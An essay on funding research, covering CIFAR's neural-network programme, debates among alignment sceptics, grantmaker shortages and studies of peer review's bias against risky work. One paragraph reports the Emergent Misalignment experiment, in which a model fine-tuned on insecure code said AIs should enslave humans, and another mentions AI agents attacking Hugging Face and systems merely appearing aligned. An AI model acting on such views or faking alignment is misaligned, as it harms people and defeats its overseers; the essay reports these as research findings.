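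Accounts of the programme's cost differ. *Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality* (2014), a Wired article, puts it at half a million dollars a year, while a later account gives about $10 million over ten years, twice as much per year. The programme held regular workshops for a hand-picked group and from 2005 ran a summer school, which had 28 participants in its first year and has since had more than 2,700. Google, Facebook and others began hiring members of the group in the early 2010s, and technology companies were soon spending billions on the group's methods. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

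The specialists of 2004 were wrong, and a grantmaker from outside their field saw something they had missed. The main algorithm for training neural networks dates from the 1980s, but according to the Wired article, computers were then too slow to handle the amounts of data the networks need. A sceptic in 1990 could fairly have said that the approach had no workable next step, and more grants to Hinton would not have made processors a thousand times faster. By 2004 computers had improved a great deal, but most specialists hadn't revised their opinion.

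Some of what neural network research had lacked came from outside the field. In 2012 Hinton and two students won a major image-recognition contest with a network they had trained on 1.2 million labelled pictures, using two graphics cards made for video games. Weinberg had thought people overrated the strategy of waiting for another field to solve their problem by accident. Here it partly worked, but only because some researchers were still working on neural networks when the hardware became available, much as Hamming had advised.

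CIFAR's contribution is hard to measure. Members of the programme told Wired that the breakthrough was inevitable and that the programme brought it forward, but they didn't say by how many years. CIFAR has an interest in telling this story, and one success doesn't show how often such bets work. Silverman's reasons for saying yes would also have applied to a determined group of cranks with a charismatic leader. The bet was sensible because it cost $1 million a year or less, so CIFAR could afford to be wrong about many groups like this one.

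### Sceptics about alignment research

The group that CIFAR backed has since split over alignment. Hinton wants far more research on keeping AI under human control. In an interview that Sandusky quotes, he compared the number of people improving AI systems with the number trying to stop them getting out of control, and asked, "Where could you make the most impact?" Bengio agrees with him, but Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two other members of the programme, have been among the best-known sceptics.

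Some critics doubt the danger itself. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that fears of uncontrollable AI and promises of miraculous AI are part of the same hype, and that both distract people from the harm AI already causes. If they are right, *V* is close to zero and no research method would make the work worth funding. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, because they expect AI to spread slowly and people to stay in control of it. They still want more money for research on AI's risks, with more of it going to questions that matter if AI develops as they expect.

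Other sceptics have said that alignment research is premature. In 2015 Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. LeCun argued in 2024 that nobody can work out how to control machines much smarter than us until someone has a design for one, just as nobody could have made jet airliners safe in the 1920s, before the jet engine existed. This is Hamming's objection applied to alignment, and someone can make it while accepting that the problem may one day be serious.

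Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better comparison than Ng's would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. That is a strong argument for starting early, but it doesn't supply a method. LeCun suggested a method in August 2025, when he proposed building AI systems that could act only to achieve goals people give them, within fixed limits. He expects future systems to work differently from today's language models, so his complaint is partly that alignment researchers are studying the wrong kind of system.

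Some sceptics think the danger is extreme. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares compare current alignment work to alchemy. They want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI because they don't expect researchers to solve alignment in time. They disagree with LeCun about almost everything else, but all three doubt that funding today's most popular alignment projects would solve the problem that worries the funders.

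Experiments offer the best reply to the claim that nobody can study alignment yet. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained a language model on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training examples so that the user requested insecure code for a security class. The code was the same, so its flaws alone can't explain the result. This is a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, and other laboratories can check the results.

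Researchers can also study real incidents, such as the agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. LeCun's comparison with the 1920s is therefore weaker than it was as an argument against all alignment research. It is still fairly strong for the hardest part, which is knowing whether a system more capable than its overseers is doing what they intend or has only learned to appear to. An experiment on a weaker model might not reveal what a stronger one would do. A funder can pay for such experiments and, without contradiction, doubt that anyone has a workable plan for the hardest part.

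### Whether too much money can spoil a field

In a 2023 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, the alignment researcher John Wentworth said he would rather have no funding at all for the field than government funding. He was answering a reader who asked why people weren't requesting public funding, after Wentworth had reported in a post that grantmakers now had more promising applicants than money.

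Wentworth used cancer research to explain why. Suppose a politician declares war on cancer and greatly increases research funding. If most of the new projects are useless, the people running them soon outnumber everyone else, and they review the papers and advise on the next grants. They will defend standards that their own work can meet. Competent researchers then struggle to find each other, and newcomers learn from the wrong people. Cancer research has advanced anyway, he said, because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, but alignment has no equivalent test. If a government spent $100 billion on alignment, he expected useless projects to make up more than 90 per cent of the field.

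Wentworth was confident that a large increase in funding would achieve less than a tenth of what its size suggested, but he wasn't sure that spoiling the field would outweigh the benefits. He became fairly sure that the overall effect would be harmful only when he added the worry that public money would also speed up the development of more powerful AI.

Another participant replied that machine learning had grown huge, largely on public money as far as he knew, and was still making good progress. He suggested that leading conferences protect its standards by rejecting about three quarters of submissions, and that experimental alignment work gives researchers similar feedback. Wentworth answered that the dangerous parts of alignment are those with poor feedback, because people don't need much research to deal with problems they see coming.

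The machine learning example shows that size alone doesn't ruin a field. It is a weaker answer to Wentworth's main point, because machine learning researchers can test a program on data it hasn't seen and count its mistakes. The contest that Hinton's group won in 2012 worked this way. Rejecting most papers also wouldn't help a field whose reviewers had the wrong standards.

Someone else gave the example of pure mathematics in France. The state pays for an unusually large number of permanent posts there, and the country's mathematicians had won 13 of the 66 Fields Medals, their subject's most famous prize, compared with 15 for the United States. Mathematicians don't test their results by experiment, but they can check a proof line by line, as another reader pointed out, whereas the mathematics in an alignment paper can be correct and have nothing to do with real AI systems.

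Wentworth's argument also depends on who chooses the grants. He thought existing funders understood the problem well enough to pick better projects than a government would. A critic in the discussion objected that private grantmakers also relied mostly on superficial signs and seldom examined the technical details. If so, private money could degrade the field in the same way, and Wentworth's preference for it would have little basis.

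Even if Wentworth was right about $100 billion, a funder can infer very little from that about the next $10 million. Wentworth also observed that alignment had fewer researchers than linguistics, itself a fairly small subject. In a field that small, experienced researchers can still read most of each other's work, and a funder can pay for better ways to measure progress before the field grows too large for them to keep up.

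## The view that people are scarcer than money

Wentworth was discussing government money under his own July 2023 post, *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now*. He wrote there that grantmakers had told him for years that they had money left over after funding every project they found promising, and that the shortage of money had appeared only in the month or two before the post. He wasn't a grantmaker and was mostly passing on what he had heard.

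Many people in the field think a shortage of people is again leaving money unspent. If they are right, an area can stay neglected even if a funder badly wants to pay for it.

### Two shortages in 2023

Other evidence from 2023 supports Wentworth's report. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had backed many alignment projects, had gone bankrupt in November 2022. A new funding round called Lightspeed Grants had $5 million to give away, and one rejected applicant reported that about 600 applicants had asked for some $150 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund that makes many small grants, put on hold roughly the bottom 40 per cent of the grants above its bar, according to the discussion under *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* notes that by September the fund expected to be $450,000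 short every month.

Several people who replied to Wentworth blamed a lack of staff instead. Open Philanthropy employees had told one of them at a conference that the organization had too few qualified grantmakers to hand out money fast enough. Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, wrote that she was the only person focused mainly on funding technical research. She had chosen not to invite open applications because she couldn't have kept up with them.

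Both accounts could be true because they described different funders. In September 2023, Linchuan Zhang hosted a question session for the Long-Term Future Fund. Habryka, then one of the fund's managers, said there that it made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. The fund could process applications but didn't have enough money to fund them all. Open Philanthropy had far more money but only one person making grants for technical research. Asya Bergal, who worked at both, warned against concluding that a project was poor value just because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it.

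Even at Open Philanthropy, staffing was only part of the problem. It had also raised its funding standard after FTX collapsed, as funders do when money is tight. Peter Favaloro, who later set up a second team there to fund technical research, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held it back. But when his colleagues looked for the opportunities they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready to start.

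Outsiders could hardly have worked this out. *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* describes how its writer spent about six months trying to decide whether to do alignment research or earn money to donate to it. None of the people the writer asked said that money was the main shortage.

### How a willing funder can leave an area neglected

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder has $100 million for the year and four grantmakers, each of whom has time to investigate and approve 20 grants of $500,000. They will spend $40 million, and the other $60 million will go unspent. Another donation won't change this, and neither will the board deciding that alignment is twice as important as it had thought. The 81st applicant will get either no answer or a refusal that looks like a judgement on the project.

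The funder could spend everything without hiring anyone by raising the average grant to $1.25 million. But few applicants outside established organisations can use that much, so a student who needs $40,000 would have an even smaller chance of funding. There were signs of this in 2022. Someone who replied to Wentworth calculated that the median AI safety grant was $239,000 at Open Philanthropy and $19,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund. They suggested that an organisation might find it easier to get $1 million from Open Philanthropy than an individual would to get $10,000 from the fund, because large and small grants can take similar work.

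When grantmakers' time is scarce, unfamiliar fields are also less likely to be funded. If a grant takes two weeks to investigate in a field the grantmaker knows and eight weeks in a new one, the new grant must be worth more than four familiar ones to justify the time. A grantmaker with no fear of blame could therefore reasonably pass over the new field year after year, though to outsiders this would look the same as timidity.

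A staff shortage can also hide the demand for money. Because Cotra didn't invite applications, she had no backlog of unread proposals to show her what she was missing. And if nobody is willing to lead a new laboratory or supervise its staff, a funder has no proposal to investigate.

### The appeal for grantmakers in 2026

Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs brings the number to perhaps 70 to 90. If the full-time grantmakers direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for about $17 million to $33 million. Hazell wrote that at Coefficient he regularly saw plausible proposals fail or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

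In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance team, appealed for more applicants in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026). He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one fewer grantmaker, he said, those millions would usually "just sit in an account for another year".

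Part of the pressure came from a change in what Muehlhauser's staff do. They still assess applications and renew old grants, but they increasingly decide what the field is missing, look for someone to found an organisation that would supply it, and help that person get started. One idea was a group that would publish credible scorecards on AI companies. Helping to start organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and Coefficient closed an open call for proposals to make room for it. That may have been the right decision, but people whose ideas weren't on Coefficient's list lost one way of suggesting them.

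Coefficient was still appealing for staff several months later. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it said that staff time was the main limit on what it could achieve, although it expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety that year. It had also found ways to get more out of each grantmaker. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. Most of its grants above $20 million date from 2026. So a funder can give out much more money with the same staff, though it gives up some scrutiny and may favour applicants who can use large sums.

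Funders have been hiring quickly too. Weronika Zurek reviewed about three years of published material for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026). She found that Coefficient's technical team had tripled in a year and that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had grown from four grantmakers to ten. She suspected that they couldn't grow much faster without losing quality, but neither organisation had said so.

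### Alexander's question

Four days after Muehlhauser's appeal, the blogger Scott Alexander asked in the comments how money could be going unspent when good organisations still wanted it. He named five that he thought could each use another $10 million well. Three of them, Palisade, Apollo and METR, study dangerous abilities or behaviour in AI systems. The other two are MATS, which trains researchers, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. Alexander hadn't thought the list through and offered it only to show that such groups exist.

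Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people temporarily to choose grants and has sometimes hired him. These grantmakers spend a month or two investigating, then direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, it must be fairly easy, and Coefficient should be able to do it too. If choosing grants well this way is too hard, he argued, the fund is doing harm and should stop. He couldn't see how the fund could be useful while Coefficient begged for grantmakers and all these groups still lacked money.

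Muehlhauser replied the next day. He declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient likes might still have a funding gap.

| Reason for the gap | Type of limit | Would another grantmaker at Coefficient help? |
|---|---|---|
| The group wants to rely on more funders, and other funders' money is scarcer | Source of money | No |
| More money would do some good, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard | Funding standard | Not directly |
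| The group recently found it could use more, but Coefficient can't check such claims every few months | Staff | Yes |
| The group is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or expansion | Staff | Yes |

He added that Alexander's information might be out of date, since a group may have just won a large grant that wasn't widely known yet. Another participant, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five groups, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not as generously as Alexander wanted.

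Only the last two reasons in the table directly support an appeal for more staff at Coefficient. A group that wants to depend less on Coefficient needs a different donor. Such donors are scarce. Zurek thinks Coefficient probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Grantmakers elsewhere could help by persuading new donors to give.

The funding standard is the most puzzling of the four reasons. A funder should reject a useful project if it will soon find a better use for the money. But Muehlhauser had just said that money would sit idle for a year, and Coefficient later argued that organisations gain more from money now than from money in two years. Suppose a year's delay reduces the money's value by a quarter. A project then deserves a grant today if it would achieve more than three quarters as much per dollar as whatever the funder would otherwise fund next year.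 If the funder expects to be short of staff next year as well, some of the money will sit idle again, so its standard should be even lower. Coefficient may have allowed for all this and still thought the next $10 million for these groups would achieve too little. Muehlhauser didn't say how high the standard was or how far anyone fell below it. He also didn't say how many gaps each reason explained, so we can't tell how many of the gaps would close if funders hired more staff.

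His answer about the Survival and Flourishing Fund was more convincing. As far as he knew, nearly all of its grants went to groups that had applied, whereas his new colleagues would probably spend most of their time on strategy and starting new organisations. Temporary grantmakers could be good at choosing among applicants without being able to do that other work. He also had doubts about some of the fund's grantees because of things he knew about them, and wondered whether people with more time would have chosen them.

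But part of Alexander's point still holds, because most of the new staff wouldn't be working on the gaps he had noticed. Filling those gaps would also take only a small share of the money in question. Five grants of $10 million would total $50 million, a twentieth of what Coefficient expected to spend on AI in 2026. Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of donors hoped to give or invest tens of billions of dollars over the next several years.

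One participant, Larks, suggested that Coefficient tell the fund which reason applied to each applicant. Coefficient would have to be careful with confidential information, but sharing the reasons could help considerably. The fund could safely support a good group that was only waiting its turn, and look harder at one that Coefficient had examined and judged not good enough.

### Whether more grantmakers would help

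Marcus Abramovitch, another participant, doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. He extrapolated from an earlier estimate to about 1,400 people working full time on AI safety and assumed there were about 50 grantmakers, or one for every 28 workers. If an average organisation has ten people, that is roughly three organisations per grantmaker. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants.

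A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the better comparison was with everyone who could work on AI safety if funded. Much of a grantmaker's job is to bring those people in. Abramovitch wasn't persuaded, and wrote that if there was plenty of money and not enough to spend it on, perhaps some grantmakers should leave and run projects themselves.

Aaron Scher made a similar argument in July. He thought the field had lots of money and few obviously strong applicants, so hiring more people to read applications would achieve little. In his view, more grantmakers would be valuable only if they could create good organisations that wouldn't otherwise exist. He expected this to be very hard and hadn't seen evidence that it worked.

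The best-known success story is only a partial answer to him. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some Stanford students were running as a side project. The programme became MATS, which started with five fellows and now takes around 100 at a time, according to an account by Berger that Hazell quotes. The small early grant evidently helped build something large. But the students already had the idea and were willing to run the programme, so we can't infer from this case how often a grantmaker can think of an organisation and then find a stranger to lead it.

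Coefficient's hiring standard also makes its shortage harder to interpret. When Muehlhauser said that Coefficient often hires fewer people in a round than it planned, someone asked why it didn't make an offer to the runner-up. He answered that too few candidates met the standard, which was high partly because managers' time is also scarce. In June a commenter posted what was apparently Coefficient's rejection email for these jobs and similar ones in biosecurity, and the email mentioned more than 1,500 applications.

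The large number of applications doesn't disprove the shortage. Hazell wrote in the same discussion that many applicants are bright and want to do good but lack other qualities a grantmaker needs. He and Muehlhauser both said that new graduates can do the job, but that experienced people who could manage them are harder to find. Still, an organisation that leaves a post empty while millions of dollars go unspent has decided that a weaker employee would be worse than the delay. It may be right, since a poor grantmaker wastes money and takes up a manager's time. But Coefficient would notice a bad hire within months, whereas it will never see the grants that a slightly weaker candidate would have found. The shortage may therefore be partly due to the same caution that incentives produce in grantmakers.

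### Trainees, supervisors and founders

In research, too, many people apply for positions while organisations have jobs they can't fill. In research she hadn't yet published, Zurek found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* gives similar rates of about 3 per cent for the Pivotal fellowship and 1 to 5 per cent for comparable programmes. These rates make talent look more plentiful than it is, because someone who applies to ten programmes counts as ten applicants.

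Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete such programmes in 2026, which is more than Abramovitch's estimate of everyone already working in the field. Few of them can start work without supervision, and experienced researchers who could supervise them are hard to find. She cites interviews in which hiring managers told John Teichman of MATS that they therefore look for people who can already work independently. A graduate who would do well with six months of guidance may be unable to find work because nobody has time to provide it. People who could manage research are especially scarce, though they needn't be outstanding researchers themselves.

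Job advertisements also support this view. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counts 69 open posts at eight organisations on 17 June. Of these, 46 per cent had senior titles and only 6 per cent, or about four posts, were open to people early in their careers. The sample is small and probably overstates how many senior people organisations hire over a year, because a job that takes eight months to fill is more likely to be listed on any given day than one that takes three weeks.

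Organisations also struggle to find heads of operations, who handle work such as hiring, contracts and finance. Zurek reports that organisations want someone experienced who also cares about AI safety, but mostly find candidates with only one of these qualities. Without such a person, an organisation may be unable to hire several more researchers even if it has the money. The training programmes compete for the same people. MATS wants to double in size by filling more than 40 full-time posts within a year, according to its advertisement for a recruiting lead.

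The evidence on founders is weaker. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn (mariushobbhahn, 2023) wrote that existing organisations were growing too slowly to absorb the available talent. He had recently started Apollo and admitted that he was biased. Three years later, Zurek had heard of organisations that struggled to find a leader, but she found no solid data showing a shortage of founders. No programme that trains founders had published evidence of one. Zurek had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on posts by Coefficient and MATS staff, who had jobs to fill or trainees to place.

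Money could relieve some of these shortages. Technical jobs typically pay better than operations jobs, and Zurek thinks that people who found or lead organisations often get little extra reward for the risk. Coefficient now encourages the groups it funds to offer higher salaries. Higher salaries can attract an experienced manager from a company within months, but an alignment researcher needs years to become experienced. Many of the people who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, when it was short of money, had just finished MATS and wanted to continue their research. Those who got grants and stayed in the field would now have three years' experience, and some could be supervising newcomers.

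## Whether funders avoid risky and unfamiliar research

Even a funder with plenty of money and staff has to choose between projects that will probably work and riskier ones that would matter more if they succeeded. If praise and blame shape grantmakers' choices, funders will probably choose safe projects too often. Researchers have looked for this bias in experiments on reviewers and in the records of large agencies.

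Many of these studies conflate risk, novelty and neglect. A project is risky if it may well fail, and novel if its ideas or methods are new. Neglect concerns how much money a whole area gets. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) gives examples that separate risk from novelty. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's idea that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers contradicted decades of medical opinion, but it was easy to test. They found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some to show that it caused gastritis. The teams racing to make human insulin in the late 1970s used existing gene-splicing techniques, but any team could have failed to make them work or lost to a rival. A survey of how many villagers carry a parasite is neither risky nor novel, though the disease may be badly neglected.

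### How reviewers score novel proposals

The best-known experiment took place in a real grant competition at Harvard Medical School. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Random assignment prevented staff from sending the strangest proposals to the most open-minded reviewers, as they might in an ordinary competition. The researchers measured novelty by checking whether earlier papers had already combined the medical keywords that described each proposal.

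More novel proposals got lower scores, mostly because evaluators marked down the most novel ones. Evaluators were also harder on proposals close to their own expertise, so they weren't simply suspicious of subjects they didn't know. The main weakness is that we can't tell from the scores whether the evaluators were wrong, since highly novel proposals may be worse on average.

Reviewers also influence each other. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Jacqueline Lane and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in two university grant competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. Each evaluator scored a proposal, saw scores attributed to other reviewers, and could then change the original score. Evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. As Azoulay and Greenblatt point out, this would hurt projects on which reviewers disagree. But the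 competitions awarded little more than $250,000 in total, and reviewers may behave differently when a laboratory's survival depends on their scores. The experiments also didn't establish that this hurts novel proposals more than others.

A field study from 2026 suggests that panel discussion hurts novel proposals more than individual scoring does. Feliciani, Christensen and colleagues examined ten years of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder where reviewers score each proposal separately before a panel meets to recommend winners. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores, but after the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win than conventional ones in the same call with the same budget and average score (reported in Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025, *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research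 Agenda*).

The average success rate was 21.4 per cent, so the panels funded about 15 to 20 fewer out of every thousand novel proposals. That difference is unfair to the applicants if the proposals were equally good, but far too small to explain why a whole field has no money. The study was observational, and panel members may have found flaws that the scores didn't reflect. Since Boudreau's evaluators marked novel work down without meeting as a panel, discussion can't be the only cause.

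Scientists can seem quite willing to take risks when asked what they would like to fund. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader found that scientists typically preferred projects on which reviewers disagreed, and that this preference was strongest among those who knew most about the subject. Carson and colleagues estimate that taking it into account would change one in ten marginal funding decisions under a process like NIH's. However, the participants weren't awarding real grants, and it is easier to favor risky projects when no colleague's job depends on the decision.

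Scoring forms may also make reviewers look more cautious than they are. Franzoni and Stephan argued in 2023 that a single score for a project's impact combines the value of success with its probability. An unlikely breakthrough then gets the same mark as a minor result that is almost certain. Multiplying value by probability is reasonable, and a low mark is sometimes right. But a scale from 1 to 6 can't show that one project's success would be worth thirty times as much as its rivals', so the funder never learns this even if the reviewer noticed it. Franzoni and Veugelers also cite evidence that reviewers give a proposal's methods about twice as much weight as its potential impact.

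### Whether reviewers' scores predict results

If scores predict how research turns out, reviewers may have good reason to mark some novel proposals down. The best evidence that scores do predict this comes from *Big Names or Big Ideas*, in which Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Even after they adjusted for the applicant's record and institution, a score one standard deviation worse went with 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer publications. Reviewers evidently learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a list of past papers.

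Other evidence suggests that reviewers' scores are much less informative. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites a study of 6,873 grants from NIH's heart, lung and blood institute. In pairs of grants where only one had produced a paper in the top tenth for citations, reviewers had ranked that grant higher just 52 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent. Both findings can be true because, in a very large sample, better scores can go with better results on average even if individual results vary so much that the scores hardly help anyone choose between two strong proposals.

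Both studies also cover only grants that NIH funded, so they don't show what the rejected applicants would have achieved. The American stimulus law of 2009 temporarily increased the budget, which allowed the same institute to fund 165 grants that had missed its cut-off, alongside 458 that had met it. The lower-scoring grants were shorter and had smaller budgets, but researchers found no clear difference in citations per million dollars. The sample was too small to prove that the two groups were equally good, but this is unusually direct evidence about marginal grants, and it suggests that proposals just below the cut-off are often worth funding.

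Some of those proposals are rejected through bad luck. Graves and colleagues (2011) estimated how often Australian applications would have succeeded with different reviewers, and found that 59 per cent of 620 funded grants would sometimes have been rejected. With this much chance involved, any agency will reject some future prizewinners even if its reviewers have no bias against risk, so a list of famous rejections can't establish that reviewers are biased.

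### Whether a lone enthusiast knows better

Some funders share Karnofsky's suspicion that averaging scores works against proposals that only a few reviewers love. They give each reviewer a "golden ticket" to fund one proposal against the others' advice. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has done this in one programme since 2017. Reviewers would often have a rejected proposal to use a ticket on. In records from one Swiss call, 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line.

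Wang tested whether a lone supporter's opinion predicts success, using papers that a leading machine learning conference had rejected. The conference publishes every reviewer's score, which grant agencies almost never do. Wang ranked 10,625 rejected papers in several ways and supposed that the conference had accepted a tenth more papers each year. One ranking ordered papers by average score, from highest to lowest. Another favoured papers with one unusually keen reviewer, measured by the gap between the highest and second-highest scores after adjusting for the average.

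Papers with the best average scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than those with a lone supporter, which did about as well as papers drawn by lottery. This is evidence against the view that averaging scores screens out the best work. But these reviewers could see a finished paper's results, which reviewers of a proposal can't do. Wang could trace later citations for only about 70 per cent of the papers. Wang also compared average citations, whereas supporters of golden tickets hope for rare, very large successes. A reviewer with only one ticket might also choose more carefully than someone who gives a high score.

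ARPA-E, the American government's agency for ambitious energy technology, goes further and lets its programme directors overrule reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) found that directors favoured proposals on which reviewers disagreed and those that reviewers called creative. They found no significant loss in short-term performance, according to Wang. But short-term performance is a poor test of projects that may take decades to produce results. The directors' choices suggest that people with the authority to take risks will use it, though ARPA-E exists to take risks, so its directors may be unusually willing to do so.

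Programme officers at NSF made much less use of a similar freedom. Between 1990 and 2006, they could make exploratory grants without outside review. Evaluators later judged the scheme highly successful at producing transformative science, but officers routinely spent only a small share of the money available. Franzoni and Veugelers take this as a sign that officers were reluctant to take risks. They may be right, but officers with full workloads could also have lacked the time to find such projects.

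### What agencies end up funding

Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya (2020) studied NIH's support for new ideas over several decades. They dated the ideas in biomedical papers by when each first appeared, and compared how likely NIH was to have supported work that built on ideas of different ages. NIH favoured ideas that were seven to ten years old over both newer and older ones, and its support for work based on the newest ideas had declined. Published papers can't show why that support declined. Reviewers may have turned against new ideas, or scientists may have stopped proposing them.

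The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to fund high-risk research with high potential gains. But Reinhilde Veugelers and colleagues found that the ERC was less likely to select applicants who had previously published highly novel work, even among applicants with many citations. The penalty was larger for people early in their careers, although those at leading institutions did not face it. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the bias against the riskiest applicants arose in the first round, when panels see only a short description of the project and the applicant's CV.

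The ERC study measures applicants' past work rather than their proposals, and someone with an adventurous record may have submitted a conventional proposal. The study also includes evidence that early-career applicants did less research that was highly novel after the ERC turned them down, apparently because they wanted their next application to be safer. If so, funders miss some novel research because applicants never propose it.

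Azoulay and Greenblatt made the most careful attempt to separate risk from novelty. NIH doesn't release rejected applications to most researchers, so Azoulay and Greenblatt examined whether it renewed existing grants. Their sample covers 103,164 grant cycles between 1980 and 2015, of which 45 per cent led to a renewal. They measured risk in four ways, using the papers each grant had produced. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth on each measure, after adjusting for features of the investigator, institution and grant.

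| Measure of risk | What counts as risky | Difference in renewal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the most and least cited papers | −9.5 points |
| Disruption | Later authors cite the work but not the papers it built on | −11.1 points |
| Pivoting | The investigator moves away from earlier topics | −6.9 points |
| Standing out | The topics differ from those of other NIH grantees in the field | −4.0 points |

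More novel grants, as measured by new combinations of keywords, were more likely to be renewed, and this advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. A study that uses novelty as a stand-in for risk could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about NIH.

This seems to conflict with Boudreau's experiment, where novel proposals lost marks. Perhaps reviewers like moderate novelty but dislike a great deal of it. The most novel proposals caused most of the drop in marks at Harvard, and NIH's preference for ideas about seven to ten years old fits this pattern. NIH had also funded every grant in Azoulay and Greenblatt's sample at least once, so the sample may already have excluded proposals that reviewers found too strange.

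The renewal study counts a grant as risky if it produced one famous paper and one ignored paper, but a panel may simply have disliked the ignored one. Some investigators probably didn't apply for renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt say they can't establish cause and effect, but they think the penalty is a lower bound because riskier proposals may already have failed in the first competition.

Funders may be right to penalize risk, since scientists can be overconfident. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore looked for cases where caution makes less sense. On most measures, the penalty was larger for new investigators, about whom reviewers know least and might learn most. They also found that, among renewed grants, the riskier ones usually led to more citations in patents. We would expect this if NIH held risky grants to a higher standard, but a few very successful grants could also raise the average,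 even if the weakest risky grant that NIH renewed was no better than the weakest safe one. For extreme outcomes, the advantage also reversed once they adjusted for how productive the grant had been.

### How grant terms affect what researchers try

Funders may get bolder research by changing the terms of their grants. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with NIH-funded scientists who had similarly strong early careers. Hughes gives long grants and doesn't demand preliminary results or expect quick success. Its investigators produced nearly twice as many papers in the top 1 per cent for citations. They also had more flops and changed direction more often, as we would expect from people taking more risks.

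The result is encouraging, but Hughes differs from NIH in several ways. It chooses people it considers exceptional, and those people might have done bolder work on any grant. Matching them with scientists who have similar records doesn't account for differences in ambition that only a selection committee could see.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham avoided this problem by asking 4,175 American professors to imagine receiving a grant they hadn't applied for. The researchers randomly varied the grant's size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length, from two to ten years. Each professor then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow, from a list that included working faster, taking more risk and moving in new directions.

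Changing a grant's terms by a realistic amount, such as 15 to 30 per cent, altered the chance that a professor would make a given change to their research by only one or two percentage points. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no clear effect on those without tenure. Extending a grant from five years to seven, as Hughes has done, would raise the share choosing riskier projects by only about three percentage points more among tenured professors than among others. Larger grants made professors slightly more likely to expand existing projects and less likely to start new ones.

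In another exercise, professors would give up only about $50,000 of a grant for an extra year to spend it. This preference varied with their circumstances, and Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's terms affect who applies more than what the winners do. That would fit with the Hughes effect coming largely from selection. But only about 3 per cent of the professors they emailed completed the survey, and people may not know how they would behave after several years of security. Hughes also changes much more than the length of a grant, so small effects from each term could add up.

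### Judging proposals and judging results

Even fair-minded reviewers with nothing to lose may prefer conventional projects. *Why Ex Post Peer Review Encourages High-Risk Research While Ex Ante Review Discourages It* (Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom, 2021) explains why with a mathematical model in which a study is more valuable the more its result changes what other scientists believe. Journal reviewers judge a finished study, so a surprising result counts in its favour. Grant reviewers have to predict the result from what they already believe, so they don't expect it to prove them wrong.

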